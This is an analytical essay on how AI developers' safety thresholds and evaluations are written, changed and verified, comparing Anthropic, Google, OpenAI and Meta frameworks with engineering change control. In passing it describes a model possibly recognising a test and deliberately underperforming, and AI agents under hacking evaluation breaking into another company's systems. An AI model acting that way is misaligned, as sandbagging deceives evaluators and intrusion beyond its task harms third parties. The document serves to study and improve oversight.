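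Some of these assumptions have numbers the company can check. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak of this kind, and watches for signs that one is worth more on the black market. It had predicted that powerful, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. By February 2026 it knew of none in more than six months, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones hackers reported privately.

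The reply works well when money, time or skill limits the attacker. It works less well against new ideas, because one person can discover a method and thousands can copy it for free. In the laboratory trial, participants could not message anyone or post questions online, so each had to solve the problems alone. Participants in the running example also work alone. The tester could reduce this weakness by giving every participant the best public guide at the start and repeating the study when a better one appears.

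Retesting also helps only if somebody can act on the new result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, and METR proposes regular trials only for releases that are reversible in this way. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, so its test has to allow for the methods that attackers will invent for as long as people use the model. Nobody can list those methods in advance, and a larger safety margin is a poor substitute when nobody can calculate how large it should be.

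The reply is weakest when the model itself is the adversary. A tester can limit a participant to 1,000 dollars, and she can restrict a model's tools and time. But those limits don't address the risk that the model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform, so she would also need evidence that the result shows what it can do within those limits.

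## Changing thresholds and tests after they are agreed

Models, attackers and tests change, so a developer will sometimes have good reason to rewrite an agreed threshold or replace an agreed test. But a developer may also be tempted to do so just because its model is about to cross a threshold. Engineers face a similar temptation when a product is late, and their procedure for changing requirements records what changed, why, and who accepted it.

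### How engineers control change

When the responsible people approve a set of requirements, that version becomes the baseline. Anyone can propose a change, but nobody edits the text until someone has worked out the consequences, which engineers call impact analysis, and a named approver has accepted them. Impact analysis means following the traceability links up and down from the requirement to be changed.

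Suppose the owner of the firm in the running example explains that six hours without a network would hurt her as much as eight, and somebody proposes to shorten the outage in H1, the statement of harm. An analyst would go through the matrix row by row:

- The owner's fear, above H1: six hours fits it better, so there is a good reason for the change.
- R1, the duty to withhold the model: the developer may have to withhold models that it could have released before.
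- H1.4, the step of keeping the network down: this gets easier, so the old success rates no longer apply. If the testers recorded how long each outage lasted, they can rescore the old results.
- E1, the check that a professional can halt the network: someone who kept it down for eight hours has also kept it down for six, so the result stands.
- The expected 10% for people with only a search engine: somebody estimated this for an eight-hour outage and has to estimate it again.

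NASA asks engineers to write requirements so that a change to one affects the others as little as possible. The glossary in the running example helps, because only the entry for "working day" needs new wording.

Sometimes the requirement is right but the project cannot meet it on one occasion. A kettle factory might get a waiver for a single batch of kettles that switch off in eleven seconds instead of the required ten. The waiver records who accepted the exception, and the ten-second limit still applies to the next batch.

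### Values still to be settled

Engineers mark a missing value "to be determined" and a provisional one "to be resolved". NASA prefers a provisional value, with an owner and a date, and wants a complete list of both kinds kept with the requirements. For the running example, the list might look like this:

| Open value | Best estimate | What would settle it | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with only a search engine | 10% | A pilot study with 30 people | The statistician | 1 March |
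| Rise that counts as dangerous | 20 points | Interviews with owners of small firms | The official named in R1 | Before the main study starts |
| How much easier real firms are to halt | None | Specialists compare the simulation with real firms | A security specialist | 1 June |

The pilot may be inconclusive. If three of the 30 people succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%, and the statistician might reasonably ask for a larger pilot. The date in the second row matters most, because an official who decides how large a rise counts as dangerous after seeing the results can also decide the verdict.

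The third row has a date but no estimate. NASA wants engineers to confirm their assumptions before a document becomes the baseline, so this document isn't ready by that rule. The developer can wait for the specialist or find someone willing to sign a waiver.

### Anthropic's 2024 compliance review

In October 2024, a year after publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described four ways in which it had fallen short of the text. It did not sort them by cause, but its descriptions are detailed enough to do so:

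| What happened | What was wrong | What the revision did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finished its evaluations three days after the three-month interval | It missed the requirement, whose definition of the interval was also ambiguous | Clarified the definition and lengthened the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the placeholder tasks in the autonomy evaluation | The requirement was ambiguous about whether this also needed a change to the policy | Dropped prespecified evaluations |
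| Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques | It missed the requirement | Replaced detailed rules with a duty to match the effort of likely adversaries |
| Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold scaling buffer | The requirement was unverifiable with the methods of the time | Replaced the buffer with informal estimates |

The three-day delay was the least serious. Anthropic used the time to improve its elicitation, and an engineer would probably have asked for a waiver and left the deadline unchanged. Doubling the interval between evaluations was a much larger change. NASA suggests asking what the worst result would be if a tolerance were doubled or tripled, and here it is that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed for three more months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It also required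 a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts both computing power and efficiency, so that a big jump in training would be assessed without waiting six months.

The placeholder tasks were in effect a "to be resolved" entry, but the policy was unclear about who could resolve it. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a better measure of the written standard, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. If so, only the test had changed, and a named approver could have accepted the replacement quickly. Anthropic went further and removed prespecified evaluations from the policy, asking instead for a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or give a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

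The missing elicitation techniques included taking the best of several answers and prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps. The old policy had also set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. Matching an adversary's effort is a more relevant standard, but reviewers can only guess how hard an adversary would try, so it is harder to check than a measurable share of computing power.

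The sixfold buffer was the gap Anthropic wanted between a tested model and the threshold. With a new assessment after every fourfold increase, it would have left a factor of 1.5 to spare. But nobody could confidently predict what a model would be able to do after that much more scaling, so no evaluation could have verified the buffer. Asking, as INCOSE does, whether the requirement was verifiable would have exposed this problem while Anthropic was still drafting. Under NASA's rule, "sixfold" could have stayed as a provisional figure with an owner and a date.

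Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. It kept none of the three figures involved (three months, 1% and sixfold). It was hard to avoid making the buffer more flexible, but Anthropic could have made the deadline clear without relaxing it by defining when the three months began and ended.

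The policy now calls for an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. Anthropic also has to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, generally in its next Risk Report. An engineering waiver is stricter because someone has to approve the departure before it happens.

### Tests that wear out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. Similarly, a kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms can't show which of two turkeys is heavier if both weigh more than that.

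METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations were already saturated in its February risk report. The remaining evidence was harder to interpret and included a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered whether Claude Opus 4.6 would probably be able to fill a certain grade of job within three months.

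The problem had worsened by August, when Anthropic's Risk Report covered "Model 2", an internal model the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report as saying that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

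Anthropic also had a newer test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the scores as 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. According to the newsletter theinnermostloop (2026), the threshold for replacing a researcher is 85%. The test still has room to measure improvement, but its scores are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 came out later than Mythos Preview and scored lower. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 but was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, a gap that thezvi equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and did not give it many general skills.

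Testers can replace a test that is no longer useful without changing the threshold, just as a new timer doesn't change the kettle's ten-second limit. But somebody has to justify the new test's passing score. Anthropic's threshold is whether models could replace its entire research staff, and it isn't obvious that a model scoring 85% on a test could do that. Testers can at least connect the old scores to the new ones by running both tests on several older models. They have to do this before the old test saturates, because after that every strong model gets the same score on it.

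### Google's movable alerts

Google's policy lets the company raise an alert threshold after a model has set it off, provided the model is still far from the critical level. Changing the threshold after seeing the result is defensible because the critical level stays where it was. Still, each increase reduces the warning time. In the running example, raising the alert threshold from eight successes among 62 people to ten would cut false alarms for a model that adds nothing from about 28% to about 9%. But if the alert doesn't go off, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below 24%, rather than about 20%. The buffer below the 30% danger line shrinks from about ten percentage points to six, less than the eight the example needs. After a few such increases, each reasonable, there might be no buffer left, and outsiders would notice only if Google published the buffer's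 size each time.

Google also does something like impact analysis when the model changes. If a new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, the company asks whether this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. If so, it carries out another full assessment.

### Telling a clarification from a weakening

One way to classify a change is to apply the old and new texts to the same cases. The change is a weakening if a case exceeded the threshold under every reasonable reading of the old text but does not under the new one. It is a clarification if the old text allowed either verdict on a case and the new text allows only one.

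The date of a clarification matters as much as its wording, because a clarification made after the results are known can let a model pass. The running example originally contrasted 30% with 10% without explaining how to compare them, so the threshold could be a rise of 20 percentage points or a tripling. Suppose a study finds that 25% of people succeed with only a search engine and 45% succeed with the model. The model reaches the threshold on the first reading but not on the second. If the developer then announces that it always meant a tripling, the model passes, even though the developer has only clarified the text.

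Anthropic keeps better records of these changes than could be expected of most developers. It publishes every version of its policy with the date it took effect, and marked-up comparisons for all revisions since version 3.0. It lists no comparison for version 3.0 itself, which was a complete rewrite. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Changes therefore have a named approver, but the officer who proposes them also interprets the policy and approves releases.

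A company's own description of a change is weaker evidence of what changed than the text itself. When Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in version 3.1, it said on its website that the substance had not changed significantly, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its changelog.

The July revision, version 3.4, is a clearer case. If AI tools double the pace of progress but only make up for a slowdown, the company has crossed the threshold under the previous wording but not under the new one. Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue without the runaway self-improvement that the threshold is meant to catch. That is a respectable reason, but the change still weakens the threshold in this case. It took effect on 8 July, one week before the cutoff date for the models and activities covered by the August Risk Report. An assessor with access to the private figures could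 find out whether the timing mattered by giving a verdict under each wording.

Testers who have kept the raw data can easily apply the old threshold as well as the new one, since they only need to score the data twice. Similarly, METR (2026) published its original review of the February report beside the updated one, listed the differences, and recommended that readers use the original.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to the company's safety goals. In February, Anthropic set a goal of matching the "current" ability of all the participants in its bug bounty (a programme of rewards for outside hackers) to find jailbreaks. In October, it declared the goal met after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The old wording is still on the page, so readers can see that the comparison group differed slightly from the one in the goal,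 although this probably made little difference.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Version 3.0, from February 2026, weakened the policy. It dropped the previous version's description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. As GovAI describes, it also removed the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and kept only the higher one for dramatic acceleration. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it hard to show that Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models and how it had reduced them.

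Critics saw this as the kind of change that a threshold is supposed to prevent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because they constrained the company, and that in the new policy "Precise language becomes vague language, throughout." The new policy's standard is a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always produce an argument that it finds convincing.

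Defenders reply that the old policy never bound Anthropic very tightly. GovAI points to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. GovAI disliked the rewrite at first, especially the loss of the pause commitment, but decided that an honest account of the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. It also noted that the existing safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, so it still did much of the work that the lower threshold had required.

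Later events give the defenders some support. In November Anthropic declared that it had met the higher threshold. This fits the idea that lighter consequences make a company more candid, though Anthropic was also about to sell shares and had reason to advertise fast progress. It then paused the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November. So the company could still pause after dropping its broad promise to do so. But a company can end a voluntary pause more easily than one it has promised, and outsiders could have held Anthropic to the old text.

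By August thezvi expected developers to ignore or rewrite a threshold when crossing it seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for relaxing them when a decision is pending. One way to set that bar would be to apply any relaxation only to models whose training starts after the change. If the old rule was foolish for the current model, the company could still request a waiver, which somebody would have to sign.

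## Judging how much detail is enough

The more detail a threshold contains, the sooner a company will have a good reason to change it. A company could keep a threshold like "the model makes cyberattacks worse" for decades, but nobody could test it. If the threshold named the network, the software versions and the exact prompts, a tester could start right away, but the threshold would probably need revising within a year. Two of INCOSE's rules help a writer decide how much detail to include between these extremes.

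### Two rules about detail

INCOSE wants the detail in a statement to suit the level of the thing it describes. For example, a household wants tea without a long wait, the kettle has to switch off within ten seconds of boiling, and its thermostat has to react within six. Each statement is detailed enough for the person who uses it. A thermostat supplier who received only the household's wish would have to guess how fast the thermostat must react. If the requirement for the whole kettle included the six-second limit, the designer could not allow the thermostat an extra second and give the switch one second less.

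INCOSE also wants statements to be "solution free", meaning they describe what is needed, not how to achieve it, unless there is a reason to constrain the design. "The kettle shall switch off by means of a steam thermostat" breaks this rule and excludes a sensor in the water, which would work even when the lid is open.

A statement of harm can break the rule by specifying how the attacker works ("halts the network by sending the staff a false email") or how the tester measures ("scores above 60% on a set of security puzzles"). The first mistake is more serious in a threat model than in engineering. A supplier who reads "steam thermostat" will fit one, but an attacker isn't bound by the statement and will exploit faulty software if that is easier. The second mistake ties the threshold to one test, and a model may score higher on it only because the puzzles were in its training data. Testers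 still need attack routes and puzzles, but these belong in the test plan.

### The running example at six levels

The table below rewrites the invented example six times. Each version keeps the wording above it and adds something.

| Level | What the statement adds | Test it supports | What two teams would still do differently | What the next level would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label | AI-assisted cyberattack | None | Everything | Other harms, such as stolen customer records |
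| 2. Outcome | Someone uses the model to halt a 50-employee firm's network for a working day | A demonstration that it can happen | One hires professionals, the other students | Other attackers, such as a gang of five |
| 3. Actor | The attacker is one person with no security training | A trial with novices | One allows two days, the other two months, and neither may include a group without the model | Novices with more money or patience |
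| 4. Resources and comparison condition | The person has 1,000 dollars and four weeks, and succeeds more often than with only a search engine | A trial with two groups | They disagree about how large a rise is dangerous | Harm below the line, such as a rise of 19 points |
| 5. Measured quantity and line | The success rate rises by at least 20 percentage points | A trial that ends in a verdict | They build different networks and give the model different tools | Faster ageing, and danger in publishing |
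| 6. Full procedure | 62 people per group, one specified network, model version, set of tools and statistical rule | A trial that others can repeat | Nothing planned, though chance still affects the results | |

A label is useful at the start of a project because it excludes little. An analyst who begins with "AI-assisted cyberattack" may still think of stolen records or a drained bank account. Once the team specifies a halted network as the outcome, it has little reason to look for others.

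A recent incident at OpenAI shows the danger of monitoring too few places. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all the other runs in which a model could use tools. Then AI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI now monitors all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

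The main drawback of specifying a full test procedure is that it becomes outdated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that details of those flaws had leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 newer flaws. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes an ability without naming a benchmark, so the company could change the test without changing the threshold.

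Publishing a full procedure may also be dangerous, because a description of how novices halted a network helps other novices do the same. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* leaves out the detailed steps of its attack scenarios while the company works out how to balance transparency and security.

Two teams that follow the same full procedure can still reach opposite results. With 62 people per group, each team has 80% power to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, so there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that one detects it and the other misses it. With 101 people per group, that chance falls to about 10%. Once the procedure is fully specified, money is better spent on recruiting more participants than on adding detail to the text.

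### A procedure for deciding when to stop

The table suggests that a statement has enough detail when two teams, working separately, would reach the same verdict from the same facts. The teams can test this by writing plans, without running a study.

1. Decide who will use the statement, and for what decision.
2. Write the statement with as little detail as that decision seems to need.
3. Give it to two teams that do not talk to each other. Ask each for a one-page test plan and for its verdict on a few made-up results.
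4. Compare the answers. If a difference could change the verdict and concerns the harm, settle it in the statement. If it could change the verdict but concerns only the measurement, settle it in the test plan. Ignore the rest.
5. For each detail added, write down what it excludes, and either write another scenario to cover that or record the gap.
6. Repeat until the verdicts agree, then stop.

Suppose two teams receive the level 4 version of the running example. Team A plans a firm that keeps its files on its own server, pays participants a bonus for success and meets them in an office. Team B plans a firm that keeps its files online, pays participants a flat wage and meets them by video. Their verdicts on the made-up results also differ, because Team A looks for a rise of 20 points and Team B looks for a tripling.

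The kind of firm and the way of comparing the rates belong in the statement, because the firm's owner would care about both. The bonus belongs in the test plan, because it affects how hard people try but is not part of what she fears. The meeting place probably doesn't matter. After one round, the statement has reached level 5, and most of level 6 is in a separate document that the testers can update without asking anyone to change the threshold.

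Writing two such plans might take a few days and would cost little compared with a 620,000-dollar study. But teams from the same company may agree because they share an assumption that neither has written down, so at least one team should come from outside. Agreement also shows only that the statement is clear, since both teams could agree about a threshold that describes the wrong danger.

Not every statement needs to reach level 5. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". That is close to a label, which is reasonable in a proposal for others to start negotiating. It would be a poor threshold, because a company could not tell from it when to stop training.

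### Google's and OpenAI's thresholds

Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios, increasing expected harm "at severe scale". Its threshold for cyberattacks is vaguer because it does not identify the attacker, so a model could meet it by helping only government hackers or only teenagers. Google has developed specific scenarios for each domain, so its testers may know much more than the threshold states.

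The company's most testable threshold concerns AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. But "any team" could mean every team or just one, and a model might be able to replace the easiest team long before the hardest. INCOSE advises writers to use "each" when they mean every one.

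OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, sorts dangers into three tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 for weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Tier 2 for cyberattacks if it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

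These thresholds do not fit neatly on the six-level scale, because a text can have a comparison condition and no actor. It is more useful to check each element separately:

| Threshold | Actor | Money and time | Comparison condition | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons | Low to medium resourced actors | No figures | A world without generative AI | "Uplift" that adds severe harm |
| Google, cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | A world without generative AI | "Sufficient uplift" |
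| OpenAI, weapons, Tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks, Tier 2 | Small organisations | Not stated | Not stated | "Substantial" uplift |

None of the four has a numerical cutoff. The comparison conditions differ between companies, and in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, the example comparison is with the AI models of 2023. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, even if everyone agreed on what the model can do.

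When Google later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also compares its model with other companies' public models. If those are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk. So a fixed comparison condition in the threshold does not prevent risk creep if the release decision depends on a comparison that changes as other companies release new models.

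### The word "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra on 1 September 2026, when it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level either by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or by taking only a general goal and then devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

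The published evidence covers one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. During the replacement benchmark, it found two more previously unknown flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome.

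It is unclear whether that amounts to "many" systems, or whether a browser is a "critical" one. A second team might have wanted to see successful attacks on power stations and banks. OpenAI's announcement also paraphrases the threshold loosely, as the ability to work "without a person guiding each step". A model that received human help twice in a week would fit that paraphrase but not the original wording, "without human intervention".

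In this case the loose reading led to more caution, and waiting for ten more successful attacks before adding safeguards would have been reckless. But a company keen to release a model could use the same wording to insist on the strict reading. OpenAI could prevent this fairly easily by stating how many systems count as "many" and listing the kinds of systems it considers critical.

### Meta's detailed cyber thresholds

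Meta goes further than Google or OpenAI. It starts from outcomes because it expects the catastrophes it wants to prevent to change less than any particular model's abilities. One outcome is a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. For that outcome, Meta describes a scenario in which a model helps an attacker break into an organisation with typical defences, for much less money or time than without frontier AI. It then gives example abilities for the scenario, such as mapping a complex network faster than a professional. Each layer has its own level of detail, much as INCOSE recommends.

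The tests come in two rounds. In the first, the model attempts simple security puzzles, and Meta measures its pass@10, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten independent tries. If the score is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model's risk "moderate or lower". Otherwise it provisionally rates the model "high", holds back deployment and starts the second round, which tests realistic attacks. For example, the model would confirm the high rating if it completed one attack on a realistic corporate network in ten tries without setting off an alarm.

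A second team could apply the 75% threshold without asking Meta what it meant, but the threshold is less strict than it may look. If all the puzzles are equally hard for a model, it can reach 75% over ten tries with a success rate of only 13% per try, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75, whereas a model that always solves three-quarters of the puzzles and never solves the rest has a success rate of 75% per try. Counting the weaker model too is probably right for a threshold meant to catch possible danger early.

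More text also leaves more room for mistakes. One sentence in Meta's procedure, read literally, sends models that score *below* the line to the harder tests, though the sentences after it make the intention clear. Meta also describes the standard for a high rating as "reliable and consistent success", which is hard to reconcile with an example that needs one success in ten tries. Two teams given a model that succeeded exactly once might well disagree about its rating.

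The simple puzzles will also saturate, but this does little harm because every strong model will then take the realistic tests. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations and expects the appropriate ones to change.

### The EU's demand for measurable tiers

The EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, and OpenAI describes its tiers for cyberattacks as measurable thresholds. In the engineering sense, a tier is measurable only if different assessors would agree about whether a model had reached it. They might disagree about OpenAI's tiers because the phrase "reasonably hardened targets" is open to interpretation.

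The two-team exercise would be a fair way to test whether a tier is detailed enough. Signatories have to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which could give the same tier to two groups of testers and compare their plans. If the plans led to different verdicts, the Office would have a specific reason to ask for better wording, and the company would know which word to fix.

OpenAI's framework puts numbers on severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But to judge whether a risk is acceptable, a regulator would also need to know how likely the company is willing to let such an incident become, and the tier descriptions contain no probability.

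### A study of twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, measured how specific such commitments are across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

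They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. In the ideal framework, a company first sets its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then writes pairs of thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, or the company pauses. Like the kettle's requirement, each pair combines a measurable condition with a measurable duty.

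The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%. The four areas differed a good deal:

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

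All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks qualified important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying which ones. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether that would be adequate, or find out afterwards whether it kept its word.

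Stelling and colleagues list three limits of their study. A company's practice may be better or worse than its document. The scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Scoring also involves subjective judgment, although others can challenge it because the reasoning is published. Another limit is that Siméon Campos co-wrote both the study and the proposal behind its criteria. A low score therefore shows that a document is far from one view of good risk management, and can't be converted into a probability of harm. The documents have also changed since the study, and Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it has since rewritten completely.

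### Fixed criteria against argued cases

Stelling and colleagues favour criteria that a company fixes in advance, because outsiders can then check them and notice if they weaken. Safeguards are the clearest example. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. A reader can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the company's 2025 framework had complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

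Meta, by contrast, gives a numerical example. On a test about biological weapons, a model that has crossed the high threshold must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. The 40% looks low, since it would allow harmful answers to as many as 60% of the jailbreak attempts. But because Meta published the number, critics can challenge it, and Meta has to defend or raise it.

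Anthropic asks for strong arguments rather than specific evaluations because it cannot yet say which evaluations would be decisive. People may disagree about which arguments are adequate, so in the long term it wants third parties, preferably regulators, to decide. It hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time.

A fixed number can be precise without measuring the danger. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. A company would cross a limit only once it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it does not depend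 on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore give a novice attacker very different amounts of help.

Engineers would recognise both complaints. A system that meets a fixed criterion measuring the wrong thing passes verification but fails validation. An argued case is acceptable in principle, since nuclear and railway engineers also rely on safety cases, but engineering practice sets conditions that Anthropic's policy only partly meets. NASA gives its provisional values an owner and a deadline, while Anthropic hopes for more specific recommendations but has set no date for them. Someone other than the product's maker usually decides whether a safety case is good enough, but at Anthropic two of its own senior officials decide.

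Anthropic's policy provides for some outside review by people who must have no financial interest in the company, receive its Risk Report with almost nothing removed, and publish their disagreements. The policy guarantees a full review only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its AI research threshold, although the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. A public review is also less useful to readers who cannot see the evidence. In its October assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

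The law gives developers reasons to be both specific and vague. The EU's Code calls for measurable tiers, but California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safest to make commitments too vague to violate.

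The most promising approach is to fix part of the decision in advance and settle the rest by argument. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold but not that it has crossed it. Meta uses tests in the same way in its two rounds, with a low fixed line and a cautious rating for any model that reaches it. Companies can fix the default outcome, the deadline and who decides even while the science of measurement is immature. The twelve-framework study supports this, since a framework combining the best existing practices would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. OpenAI already has one such rule for monitoring its research, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

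For the running example, such a rule might be:

*When the model halts the simulated network at least once in ten tries without human help, the developer shall treat the model as dangerous until the four-week study excludes a rise of 20 points, or until two outside reviewers separately accept a written argument that the rise is smaller.*

The ten tries would miss a model that cannot finish the attack alone but could help a person do so, so the developer would also need the shorter tests with novices. The two reviewers serve the same purpose as the two teams. If the reviewers disagree, the argument isn't clear enough yet, and the developer has to keep the safeguards in place while it improves the argument or runs the study.
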